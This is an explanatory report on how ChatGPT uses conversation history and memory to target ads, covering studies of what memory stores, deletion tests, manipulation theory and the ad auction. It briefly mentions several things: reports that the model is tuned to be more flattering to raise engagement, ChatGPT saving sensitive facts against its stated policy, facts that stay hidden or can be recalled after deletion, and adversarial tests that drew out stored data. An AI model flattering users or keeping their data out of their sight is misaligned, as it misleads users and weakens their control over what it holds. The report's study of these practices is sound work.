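# Chatbot conversation history and memory in ad targeting: manipulation risks, company promises and privacy law

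## Why ads based on chatbot conversations cause concern

Some companies that run AI chatbots now sell ads and choose them partly from what people type. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. People use them to plan dinners and fix spreadsheets, but also to ask about symptoms, debts and failing marriages. Critics fear that a company with a record of these conversations could use it to sell people things when they are least able to judge the offer. OpenAI replies that ads pay for free access and that its rules protect users.

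A conversation log is the stored text of a user's exchanges with a chatbot. A memory is a fact about the user, or a reference to a past chat, that the chatbot keeps and uses in later conversations. If a user mentions in March that their son cannot eat nuts, the log holds that sentence and the rest of the conversation. A memory may hold only the allergy, and the chatbot can use it in June to suggest a nut-free birthday cake even if the user hasn't mentioned the allergy again.

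### Contextual and personalised ads

*Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of a person on ChatGPT's free plan who asks for help choosing a mattress. An ad may appear next to the answer, based on the question and the person's rough location and type of device. This is a contextual ad, meaning one chosen from the current conversation and basic facts such as location and language. It works much like the ads search engines have long sold against search terms.

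A personalised ad draws partly on stored information about the user, such as past chats, memory or earlier ad clicks. If the mattress shopper had talked last month about moving into a tiny flat, a personalised system might pick an ad for a folding bed, which seems harmless and even helpful. It is less obvious that the shopper would welcome an ad based on what the system inferred from a chat about a divorce.

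OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* lists past chats, memory, and the ads a user has hidden or engaged with as information that can be used to personalise ads. It also lists the current chat, "including personalized model responses". Users who turn personalisation off still get ads, chosen from the current chat. But when memory has shaped a reply, that reply brings older information into the current chat, so the distinction between personalised ads and ads based only on the current chat is less clear than the definitions suggest.

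The kind of ad a person gets also depends on where they live. From the first day of testing in the United States, OpenAI used past chats as one of the signals for selecting ads. Under its privacy policy for the European Union, according to *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026), personalised ads require the user's consent and may draw on earlier chats, while generic ads use the current chat, location, time of day and device type. OpenAI says it will not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

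### From early warnings to the launch

*From chatbots to adbots*, published by Privacy International in November 2024, pointed out that Microsoft was already placing ads in its Copilot chatbot and that Snapchat was testing sponsored links in its own. OpenAI had said it was not interested in putting ads into ChatGPT's conversations, but Privacy International advised readers to be sceptical, since Facebook and Instagram had also gone years without ads before introducing them.

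The group's main argument was that people type a few words into a search engine but explain themselves to a chatbot. Chatbot users might give their children's names while looking for gift ideas, ask how to get through a divorce, or mention that they feel very depressed. Advertising companies traditionally built a picture of a person by tracking visits across many websites, whereas a single chat log can hold facts about someone's health, work and favourite films, in their own words. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, similarly contrasts search engines, which answer separate questions, with assistants that increasingly draw on earlier interactions.

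Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also sounded uneasy about the idea. At a Harvard event in spring 2024, covered by The Harvard Crimson (2024), he called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". According to *For whose sake*, an essay in DT Next, he also said there that ads "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives with the company providing the service". Critics later made a similar argument against OpenAI. Altman's position then softened, according to Search Engine Land, from describing ads as a "last resort" to hoping that OpenAI could find an ad product that would be a "net win" for the user.

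Money was probably a major reason for OpenAI's reversal on ads. In *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights discussed the reversal alongside internal OpenAI documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI announced its plans on 16 January 2026 and began testing ads in the United States on 9 February, for logged-in adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. By August it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

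### Zoë Hitzig's argument

Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who had spent two years helping to shape how the company built and priced its models, resigned on the day the test began. She explained why in a guest essay for The New York Times, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. The essay is the best-known statement of the worry, and its argument has four steps.

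Hitzig writes that for several years ChatGPT's users produced "an archive of human candor that has no precedent", in part because they believed they were talking to something with no ulterior agenda. She cites no survey for this, and people have other reasons to be frank with a machine, such as convenience or embarrassment in front of other people. But her point about fairness doesn't depend on why users were candid. Much of the archive dates from before ChatGPT carried ads, so its users could not have considered advertising when they decided what to type.

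Chatbot conversation histories contain medical fears, relationship problems, and beliefs about God and the afterlife. This is the least controversial part of the case for concern. *Advertising to the distressed*, published in BMJ, makes a similar point from medical ethics. It observes that people use chatbots as something close to therapy, but a therapist's duties of confidentiality do not bind the companies in the same way.

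The third step is about incentives, and the rest of the argument depends on it. Hitzig expects the first version of ChatGPT's ads to follow OpenAI's published principles, but she worries about later versions because she thinks a business dependent on ad revenue will be under strong pressure to break those principles. As early evidence, she mentions reports that OpenAI already optimises for daily active users, "likely" by making the model more flattering. This evidence is thin, but later events better support her broader point about commercial pressure. By autumn 2026, the company had released a flurry of new tools to attract advertisers, as The Information reported in *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices*. This confirms the pressure but doesn't show whether OpenAI has given way to it, since a company can pursue ad revenue without breaking any promise about data.

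Finally, Hitzig cites Facebook as a precedent. In its early years, Facebook promised that users would control their data and vote on policy changes. It later abolished the votes, and the US Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes it had marketed as giving users more control had made private information public. Hitzig blames gradual pressure from an advertising model that rewarded engagement. The parallel is a fair warning, but it is one case, and OpenAI has large subscription and business revenues to rely on besides advertising.

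It can be hard to tell whether a company is weakening its promises about ads. In January, OpenAI said it would test ads "based on your current conversation". Its launch statement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), added past chats and past interactions with ads. Although a critic could say OpenAI weakened its promise within a month, the January wording looks more like an incomplete first description, because the same announcement told users they could turn personalisation off. That option makes little sense unless the company already planned to personalise ads.

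None of this makes Hitzig an opponent of advertising. She writes that she does not believe ads are immoral or unethical, that AI is expensive to run, and that ad revenue can help keep the best tools from going only to those who can pay. Top-tier chatbot subscriptions cost $200 to $250 a month when she wrote. What she rejects is the choice between excluding poorer users and exploiting them, and she proposes three ways around it:

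- **Cross-subsidy.** Businesses that use AI at scale for valuable work people once did would pay a surcharge, and the money would fund free or cheap access for everyone else. American telecom companies already pay into a fund that keeps phone and broadband service affordable in rural areas and for people on low incomes.
- **Binding oversight.** OpenAI could keep its ads but submit to an independent board that included representatives of its users. The board would decide which conversational data the company may use for targeting, what counts as a material change of policy, and what users must be told. Her partial precedents are worker seats on German supervisory boards and Meta's Oversight Board, whose effectiveness, she concedes, critics have questioned.
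- **Independent control of data.** A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to its members would hold the data. She points to MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members store health data and decide case by case whether researchers may use it.

Only the cross-subsidy would remove the need for ads, and it depends on business customers accepting higher prices in a competitive market. The board would address her concern about incentives most directly, because it takes the decision away from the people under pressure, but she does not explain why a company would agree to it unless a law required it. The MIDATA model fits least well because an ad system has to pick an ad while the reply is still on the screen, whereas a person can think over a research request for a week.

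### OpenAI's case for ads

OpenAI had set out most of its answer before Hitzig resigned. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) argued that ads would let more people use its tools with fewer limits or without paying. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, made the same case at Davos in January. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026) quotes her describing the mission as AI for humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay". Altman repeated the point in February, when Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, ran Super Bowl commercials showing ads interrupting private conversations. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported that he said OpenAI would never run ads like that.

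OpenAI also says that ads do not influence answers. The ads are labeled and run on separate systems from the chat model, and advertisers cannot alter a reply. The company says it keeps conversations private from advertisers, who receive only totals such as views and clicks. Users can clear their ad data, pay for a plan without ads, or use a free account without ads but with fewer messages and features. In March, OpenAI reported that the test had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it published no figures.

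The argument about access is serious, and Hitzig accepts most of it. The assurances largely fail to address her objection, though. A promise that advertisers never see a chat protects people from disclosure to outsiders, but she is concerned about what OpenAI itself does with the chat. An advertiser can submit an ad, set a bid and learn nothing about anyone, while OpenAI's system uses a person's past conversations to decide that this person should see the ad. Both sides can therefore be right about the facts and still disagree about the danger. Likewise, an honest answer with a well-chosen ad beneath it satisfies the independence principle, but that principle doesn't cover how the ad affects the reader.

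### What counts as manipulation

Advertisers have always tried to influence people, so manipulation needs a definition that separates it from ordinary influence. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives a widely used one and illustrates it with a car dealership manager who wants her staff to work late. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer in summer, so late hours would bring more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because she openly gives the staff reasons they can weigh and reject. Threatening to fire them is coercion, because it leaves them only one acceptable option, though they know what is happening. Manipulation instead interferes with how people decide, so that they act without understanding what influenced them.

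The three philosophers therefore define manipulation as intentionally imposing a hidden influence on someone's decision-making. This does not require lying. In one of their examples, friends who want someone to drink less quietly post true articles about the calories in alcohol where that person will see them. The person makes a good decision as a result, but would feel manipulated on finding out. In a companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), the same philosophers argue that losing control over one's own choices is a deeper harm than any loss of money.

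Susser and colleagues also separate manipulation from manipulative practices. Showing that someone was manipulated requires showing that the attempt worked, which outsiders can seldom do with online ads. A practice is easier to judge because it counts as manipulative if a reasonable person should expect it to result in manipulation. They give three signs of such a practice: the influence is hidden, it exploits a weakness in how people decide, and it targets particular people. Only the first is strictly necessary. Targeting makes a practice more worrying but does not by itself make it manipulative, so the nut-free cake ad that reaches the right parent is not manipulative.

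Other philosophers doubt that manipulation must be hidden. One of their examples is an employee who openly tempts a co-worker, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse in order to beat her to a promotion. Susser and colleagues reply that a target who sees the temptation has either been coerced or been moved by bad reasons. That seems too simple, since the employee is clearly exploiting a weakness whether or not the co-worker notices. A somewhat broader definition covers both hidden and open cases: manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a person's weaknesses or bypassing their judgement, often without their noticing.

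The dispute matters for chatbot ads because they are labelled, and a label identifies an ad without explaining why someone is seeing it now. The mattress shopper can guess the reason, but someone whose ad came from a conversation three weeks ago may have no idea unless they open the menu where OpenAI offers an explanation. On the strict account, a clearly labelled ad can therefore still have a hidden influence. On the broader account, even a full explanation would not excuse an ad that preyed on someone's distress.

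For an ad to exploit what someone told a chatbot, four things have to happen in order. The person discloses something that an ad could exploit. The company stores it, in a log or as a memory. Its ad system then uses that information to select an ad. Finally, the ad affects the person in a way that an ad chosen without the information would not have. The company's own promises, or privacy laws in Europe and the United States, can prevent that effect if they stop any step after the disclosure.

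## What people tell chatbots and what memory keeps

### How much people disclose

The most direct evidence on what people tell chatbots comes from volunteers who give researchers their conversation logs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people in the United States and Europe to request their ChatGPT histories and share them. They collected about 138,000 conversations and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the messages.

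GPT-4o labeled 35% of the study's conversations as containing personal data. In a sample that humans checked, its personal data labels were right 79% of the time. Health information appeared in 11.7% of messages and personal views or feelings in 10.7%. Health was also the most common topic, at 10.1%, followed by finance at 9.4%, while mental health accounted for another 5.7%. People asked about skin care, weight loss, drug doses and possible diagnoses, and their money questions covered tax, credit and investments. The participants were heavy users, because the study included only people with at least 100 conversations.

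Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and reported personal health data in 21% of them. The largest group of these disclosures was fairly mundane, with people giving their age, gender or job to put a health or fitness question in context. Stigmatised conditions, such as mental illness, HIV or drug use, were the main disclosure in 8% of the health conversations, or about 1.7% of all conversations. At that rate, the median user, with 75 conversations, would have had about one such conversation, though a few people probably account for many of them.

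A chatbot's design affects how much people tell it. In interviews reported in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, including details of grief and trauma, and most took no steps to protect their privacy. Chatbots also prompt users to say more. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT conversations in which the user took up a suggestion or answered a follow-up question rose from about 11% to almost 50% after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

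### Whether people expect advertisers to benefit

There is much less evidence on what people think will happen to these disclosures. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Participants commonly believed that chatbot companies passed data to third parties for profit, and they raised the possibility of intrusive or offensive ads based on their conditions. Most were still willing to share such information to get useful answers, with abortion the main exception.

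At least some people suspect a commercial motive and confide anyway, which complicates Hitzig's claim that people were candid partly because they thought the chatbot had no ulterior agenda. The people who suspected this pictured a company selling data to outsiders, though, which doesn't quite match OpenAI's account of its system.

Other users are more trusting. Kaleva and colleagues describe 21 earlier interviews with people who used chatbots for mental health support. Many of them wrongly assumed that American medical privacy law covered what they typed. The participants also tended to treat emotional disclosures as less risky than financial details, a pattern that *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) also describes. Interviews with so few people can show that both attitudes exist, but not which is more common among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions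 of users.

### How a remark becomes a memory

ChatGPT has two kinds of memory. OpenAI began testing the older kind, called saved memory, in February 2024. While the model prepares a reply to a user's message, it also assesses whether the message contains something useful for later. If so, it sends a short note to a memory tool, which appears as "bio" in users' exported data. The tool stores the note, and ChatGPT can then add it to the text the model receives in later chats. For instance, when researchers typed that they preferred work-life balance, ChatGPT saved the preference without being asked.

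The newer kind draws on past chats and does not depend on a fixed list of notes. OpenAI introduced it for paying users in April 2025 and gave free users a lighter version that June. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes a background process that reviews many conversations and keeps rewriting a general picture of the user. A note that someone is going to Singapore in July can later become a note that they went there. In June 2026, OpenAI also began moving paying users in the United States to a more capable version and said free and Go users, the ones who see ads, would follow within weeks.

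How a user removes a fact depends on whether ChatGPT stored it as a saved memory or draws it from past chats. A saved memory remains after the chat it came from is deleted, so the user has to delete both. Information from past chats has no single entry to delete. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can view a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary may leave things out. They can also select "Don't mention this again", which reduces later references to a fact without deleting its source. Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

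### The Algorithmic Self-Portrait

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at what saved memories contain. They searched for every use of the memory tool in the files of 80 of the people who had donated their ChatGPT histories to the *Bowling with ChatGPT* project. They found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80.

The researchers first checked whether the user had asked ChatGPT to save each entry. They searched the preceding message for words such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory", and found a request in only 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without a detected request. A keyword search can miss requests phrased in other ways, and the trigger words listed in the paper are English, although nearly half of the 65 people chatted mainly in other languages. But the finding looks solid, because Zaman and Hoque repeated the test on 7,051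 entries, with trigger words in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and an allowance for typing errors, and found requests for fewer than 5%.

It also fits poorly with some of OpenAI's own descriptions. *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* defines saved memories as details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. *Memory in ChatGPT* is more accurate because it also includes details that ChatGPT saves as useful context. Users may not notice when ChatGPT saves these details, because the "memory updated" notice did not appear every time in Zaman and Hoque's own trials.

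GPT-4o then classified the entries by content, labeling 28% as containing personal data and 7% as containing special category data. EU law protects special category data most strongly, and it includes data on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Health was the most common type, and 35% of participants had entries containing health information.

Dash and colleagues also report psychological information in 52% of entries. This figure is the most likely to mislead because their definition is broad, covering wants, plans, beliefs and feelings. Desires, which include simple preferences, appeared in 73% of the psychological entries. Emotions appeared in 14% of them, or about 7% of all entries. These emotional entries are the most relevant to manipulation. One noted that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. Another entry, classed as psychological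 because it described a fear, recorded that someone was afraid of failure when making major career decisions.

Most of the entries were faithful to what people had written. GPT-4o rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana.

The study has limits. Its 80 participants, 58 of them men, came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. GPT-4o's privacy labels agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 88% of the time. Errors of that size matter most for rare categories. If the model wrongly flagged even a few harmless entries in every hundred, the true share of special category data could be well below 7%.

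The study's figures imply that about 4% of all memories contained health information. Zaman and Hoque's headline figure is 41%, but most of those entries record only age, gender or occupation. Symptoms and stigmatised conditions together make up 3.7% of the memories they examined. The comparison is rough because the two definitions are not identical, but the results suggest that health facts are a small but real part of what ChatGPT saves.

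Garimella's exploratory analysis, *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, covers 12,112 memories from 766 users, probably including many of the same donors that Zaman and Hoque studied. About 65% of the memories contained nothing more sensitive than a project or a preference for concise replies. Garimella classified only 84 as "highly sensitive", but these included lists of psychiatric drugs with doses.

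### The policy on sensitive facts

When OpenAI launched memory, it said in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that it was taking steps to steer ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details" unless the user explicitly asked. Dash and colleagues found the same assurance still in OpenAI's help pages in January 2026.

Requests from users cannot explain all the sensitive entries. About 144 of the 2,050 entries (7%) contained special category data, but the researchers detected only 84 requests of any kind. Even if every request had concerned something sensitive, about 60 sensitive entries would remain that nobody had asked for. The labelling errors make the exact number uncertain, but ChatGPT clearly saved some facts that it was supposed to avoid under the policy given to users.

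The policy may still have had some effect. Zaman and Hoque found that symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory, and that stigmatised conditions fell from 8% to 5%. These figures run counter to their argument that memory disproportionately retains high-risk medical facts. A filter may explain some of the drop, or a passing rash may simply be less useful to remember than someone's job. They argue more convincingly that memory can turn a passing detail, such as a cough and a low fever mentioned in one conversation, into a standing description of the user.

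By autumn 2026, *Memory in ChatGPT* no longer gave this assurance and instead told users: "Sensitive information can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT." The new wording reflects the studies' findings more honestly. It also shifts responsibility for protecting sensitive information from the company to users, who now have to check their settings or choose a temporary chat without personalisation.

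Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what ChatGPT might remember from a message and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o judged that at least 94% of the new versions revealed less about the user, and human reviewers found that around nine in ten still served the original purpose.

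The test did not show whether ChatGPT would save fewer memories, because GPT-4o only compared the two wordings. A general question about quitting cannabis may keep the user's habit out of ChatGPT's memory, but the subject remains in the current chat, which is enough to target a contextual ad.

### Hidden entries and incomplete deletion

The donated logs show saved entries from the older system, but they cannot show what a chatbot keeps out of its user's sight. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested whether chatbots keep such hidden information. They invented two people, each with about 83 personal facts unusual enough that a chatbot could not easily guess them. In June and July 2026 they worked these facts into ordinary conversations with five assistants, without asking the assistants to remember anything. They then deleted the chat history, left the memory in place and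 checked what remained, first in the list of memories that users can see and then by asking the assistant questions. In a separate test they deleted both the chats and the memory, waited 48 hours and asked again.

| Assistant | Facts stored | Facts in the visible list | Direct questions that still revealed a fact after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 27% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 13% |
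| Copilot | 40% | None | 24% |
| Gemini | 34% | None | 0% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 0.6% |

ChatGPT stored the most, including 91% of the health facts and all the financial ones, but its visible list showed only about half of what it had stored. Claude stored the least overall but also stored every financial fact. Asking directly about particular facts revealed, on average, 21 percentage points more than the visible lists did. An illness that doesn't appear on a user's list may therefore still be in the assistant's memory.

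The storage figures probably overstate what happens in normal use. The researchers packed each invented life into about 13 conversations, so the assistants received far more personal facts per message than most people would give them. They also used only two invented people and free accounts. OpenAI was preparing to move free users to its new memory system in the same weeks, so it is unclear which version the ChatGPT figures apply to.

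Facts that ChatGPT still revealed 48 hours after deletion included a history of bowel disease, drug use and estrangement from parents. OpenAI tells users that deletion can take time to spread through its systems, and it allows itself 30 days to remove information drawn from past chats. The test therefore shows that deletion is not immediate, but only a test after a month or more could show whether it fails.

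Jarin and colleagues also ran adversarial tests, which imitate misleading or manipulative input. These tests made most of the assistants store more, and drew out some facts that direct questions had not. With those tests included, all five assistants revealed at least some information after deletion.

### Stated facts and guesses

Older advertising systems had to infer most of this from likes, searches and clicks. Dash and colleagues point out that these reveal only broad interests. Someone who searches for joint pain and opens two articles about arthritis may have the disease, or may have a mother who does. One participant's ChatGPT memory, by contrast, recorded that the user has rheumatoid arthritis.

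When people tell a chatbot a fact, they may also give the circumstances. Garimella found a memory in Portuguese that recorded missed mortgage payments, the dates they were due and the threat of foreclosure. An ad system using only clicks might have placed that person among people interested in loans, but it would have had much more trouble working out that they were about to lose their home, and when.

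But memories are not always better evidence than clicks. People tell chatbots about things they are only considering, whereas clicks and purchases record what someone did. People also use chatbots to write fiction. Dash and colleagues found a memory entry about a career change to creative director of a sustainable fashion brand. It came from a request to give someone a more interesting occupation than travel writer.

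Other entries are accurate but describe people other than the user. In Garimella's sample, 703 memories contained identifying details about someone else, such as a spouse's employer or a child's name and age. More than a quarter of users had at least one of these memories. The people described never agreed to this and cannot see or delete the entries.

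## How a conversation is used to choose an ad

OpenAI has described ChatGPT's ad system in help pages for users, separate pages for advertisers, and a technical account from October 2026. These descriptions agree on the main steps but leave out most of the numbers.

### From message to shortlist

OpenAI's system first checks whether the person can be shown ads. By October the ad programme had reached free and Go users in 89 countries. OpenAI shows no ads to accounts it has identified as belonging to someone under 18, partly through age-prediction software that uses account details and behaviour. People who use ChatGPT without logging in can get ads, but only ones suitable for all ages. OpenAI also says it keeps ads away from sensitive conversations, such as those about health or politics.

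The system then works out what the conversation is about by turning it into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers, so the system can look for ads whose numbers are close to the chat's. Someone who complains of sore knees after a mountain walk could get an ad for hiking poles without typing the word "poles".

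A language model trained further for this job also interprets the chat and nominates ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes it as a custom model that interprets "multi-turn intent", meaning what a person wants, judging from several messages. If someone asks about Lisbon, then travelling with toddlers, then cheap flights in May, the model can infer that they are planning a family holiday.

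OpenAI's system decides which conversations an ad fits, but advertisers influence the match through what they write. The system uses an ad's title, its text and its landing page, the web page that opens when someone clicks. It also uses "context hints", in which the advertiser describes the conversations, topics or keywords where its product may be relevant. A tent seller might write "people planning their first camping trip". OpenAI tells advertisers that hints guide the matching but are not exact-match keywords and do not guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular conversation.

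Language models can judge this kind of fit fairly well. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an ad system, compared automated ratings of how well ads fitted a text with ratings by 36 people. Ratings by GPT-5, an OpenAI model, agreed with the group's average more closely than those of 29 of the 36 people. The experiment did not involve OpenAI's ad system, but it suggests that matching an ad to a conversation is no longer the hard part.

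When a user has ad personalisation on, the system can also use past chats, memory and earlier interactions with ads to choose an ad. OpenAI lets users view and delete a list of "topics" used to make ads more relevant, which appears alongside their ad history. Deleting the list does not affect their chats. OpenAI therefore seems to keep a summary of a user's interests for advertising, separate from the memories described earlier.

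OpenAI says it uses "select signals" from a person's wider use of ChatGPT, but it does not say how detailed those signals are. The ad system might receive a memory such as "has missed three mortgage payments", or only a broad topic such as "home finance". Detailed memories would make it much easier to find people in trouble, so the level of detail is probably the most important gap in OpenAI's public description.

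The system also checks each ad's relevance and likely engagement, whether it fits the advertiser's targeting choices and OpenAI's policies, and whether the campaign has budget left. It removes duplicates, and a last check can suppress an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late to display. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad. Because the ad system is separate from the model that writes the answer, a slow ad does not delay the reply.

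### How the auction works

If several ads pass these checks, OpenAI chooses between them by auction. At launch, it said it would show first the ad "most relevant to your chat". It now says on its user help page that it ranks ads using both relevance and advertisers' bids. On its page for advertisers, it describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" that aims to maximise value for advertisers and users. OpenAI does not publish the exact formula.

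In the usual formula for ads that are paid for by the click, each ad gets a score:

score = bid × predicted chance of a click

The bid is the most an advertiser will pay for one click. The formula multiplies the bid by the chance of a click because the platform earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks, however high the bid. In a second-price auction, the winner pays only what it needs to stay ahead of the runner-up, which is often less than its bid.

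An invented example shows what memory could change. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for cheap dinner ideas, and two ads reach the auction, one from a lender bidding $3 a click and one from a meal-kit company bidding $5. The bids are realistic, since OpenAI recommends that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click, but the click rates are made up.

| Ad | Bid | Predicted click rate | Score |
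|---|---|---|---|
| Loan, without memory | $3 | 1% | 0.03 |
| Meal kit | $5 | 1.5% | 0.075 |
| Loan, with a remembered money worry | $3 | 4% | 0.12 |

Without memory, the meal kit wins by 0.075 to 0.03. But suppose the user told ChatGPT last month that they were worried about money, and the system has learned that people with such worries click on loan ads more often. It raises the loan's predicted click rate to 4%, above the 2.5% needed to match the meal kit, and the loan wins by 0.12 to 0.075.

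The platform also earns more. In the usual second-price calculation, the winner's price per click is the runner-up's score divided by the winner's click rate. The meal-kit company would have paid $2 a click, or 3 cents each time its ad appeared. The lender pays about $1.88 a click, well under its maximum bid, but people click its ad more often, so the platform makes 7.5 cents per appearance, more than twice as much.

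A cheaper loan to replace an expensive one might be exactly what the user needs, while a short-term loan at a very high interest rate could make things much worse. The predicted click rate measures only how likely the user is to click, not whether the loan would help them. OpenAI says its auction takes account of value to the user, but it doesn't explain how it measures that value.

The lender in this example wrote an ordinary ad, and the engineers built a system to predict clicks. Nobody had to intend to exploit the worry. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires intent, so it fits this case poorly. Their reasonable-person test for a manipulative practice fits better, because a company that predicts clicks from private conversations should expect some of its best predictions to come from people's troubles.

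Xu and colleagues' model helps explain why memory is valuable for choosing an ad. They multiply an advertiser's bids on broad categories, such as hotels or airlines, by the probability that each category fits a given point in the conversation. They note that the text at that point does not fully reveal things like a user's budget or current mood. In their example, a traveller reading about transport to New York might want a first-class flight after receiving a bonus, or a seat on a coach if money is short. Their system has to infer which applies, whereas a chatbot with memory may already have the bonus on record.

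### Customer lists and 404 Media's test

Advertisers can also upload their own list of people's contact details or device identifiers. OpenAI looks for matching ChatGPT accounts, and the users it finds form a "custom audience". According to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, the list can contain email addresses, phone numbers or the advertising identifiers that Google assigns to Android phones. Advertisers can also upload hashed emails and phone numbers, which software has turned into fixed strings of characters that hide the originals.

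An advertiser can show its ads only to the people on a list, or to everyone except them. It can also multiply its bid for them by anything from 0.1 to 10. Restricting ads to a list or changing bids requires at least 25,000 matched users. Advertisers can now use smaller lists, but only to exclude people. PPC Land's *OpenAI drops 25,000 user floor for ChatGPT ad exclusion audiences* reports that the rules originally published in July 2026 barred smaller lists altogether. An advertiser that includes one list and excludes another must still have 25,000 people left, so it can't target one person by uploading a large list and excluding everyone else on it.

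In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026), a journalist at the technology news site 404 Media, describes buying two ChatGPT ads that read, "ChatGPT isn't private. OpenAI hires humans to read users' chats. Learn more." Both linked to an earlier 404 Media article about contractors who read real users' prompts. In the context hint, he asked for people discussing privacy, the privacy of ChatGPT chats, or current technology and AI. One of the ads then appeared in ChatGPT.

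The test showed that a small buyer could place an ad, even one hostile to OpenAI, and aim it at a topic of conversation. It did not use list-matching, because 404 Media made its ad without using people's personal data (Cox, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*). The findings about email addresses and phone numbers are about what OpenAI's tools offer advertisers, and OpenAI's own instructions confirm them.

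OpenAI told 404 Media that it deletes uploaded files after processing, usually within 24 hours. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026), OpenAI also said that being on a list "does not, by itself, cause an ad to be shown", and that advertisers cannot see which individuals matched or select specific people. When Cox asked whether OpenAI hashes raw contact details on upload, as Meta does, OpenAI did not answer directly and repeated that advertisers can upload either raw or hashed details.

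The reply is accurate but incomplete. The minimum of 25,000 makes it hard to single out one person, but it does much less to prevent the targeting of a vulnerable group. A large lender could easily have 25,000 past customers who had fallen behind on payments, although OpenAI does set eligibility and data-use requirements for such lists. Being on a list does not guarantee that someone will see an ad, but it can decide an auction. In the loan example, a lender that tripled its bid for people on its list would raise its score without memory from 0.03 to 0.09, enough to beat the meal kit.

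Cox acknowledges that this kind of targeting is fairly standard in advertising, but objects that many ChatGPT users may not realise an ad can reach them because someone uploaded their phone number. OpenAI's help page for users does little to correct this. It says ads use information that "stays within ChatGPT", and mentions advertisers' "targeting selections" without explaining that these can include uploaded lists. The practice may soon grow. *LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting* (Osmundson, 2026) relays a report that LiveRamp, a company that helps businesses match their customer records to ad platforms, will enable customer targeting for ChatGPT ads.

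### What advertisers receive

OpenAI gives advertisers totals for how often an ad appeared, how many people clicked, what the campaign cost and how many conversions (actions the advertiser wants, such as purchases) followed. OpenAI says it withholds users' chats, memories, names, email addresses, precise locations and IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. If a user messages an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser gets only those messages.

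OpenAI also keeps control of ad delivery as more companies help to sell the ads. Its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* lists agencies such as WPP and technology firms such as Criteo as partners that help with budgets, bids and the ads themselves, while OpenAI's system "controls all delivery decisions". In late 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals with Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that advertisers were also bidding through Magnite's and PubMatic's software, with OpenAI's system still in control of the ads.

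A click can reveal slightly more than these rules suggest. Advertisers can add tracking labels to the links in their ads and write separate context hints for different groups of ads. Suppose a lender creates a group for "people struggling to repay credit cards" and labels the links in those ads with the group's name. When someone clicks and fills in an application, the lender can connect that person's name to the label. The lender hasn't seen the conversation, and the person may have been talking about something else, because hints are only a guide. But it has some reason to think the applicant is in difficulty, which it wouldn't have if the person had typed in its web address.

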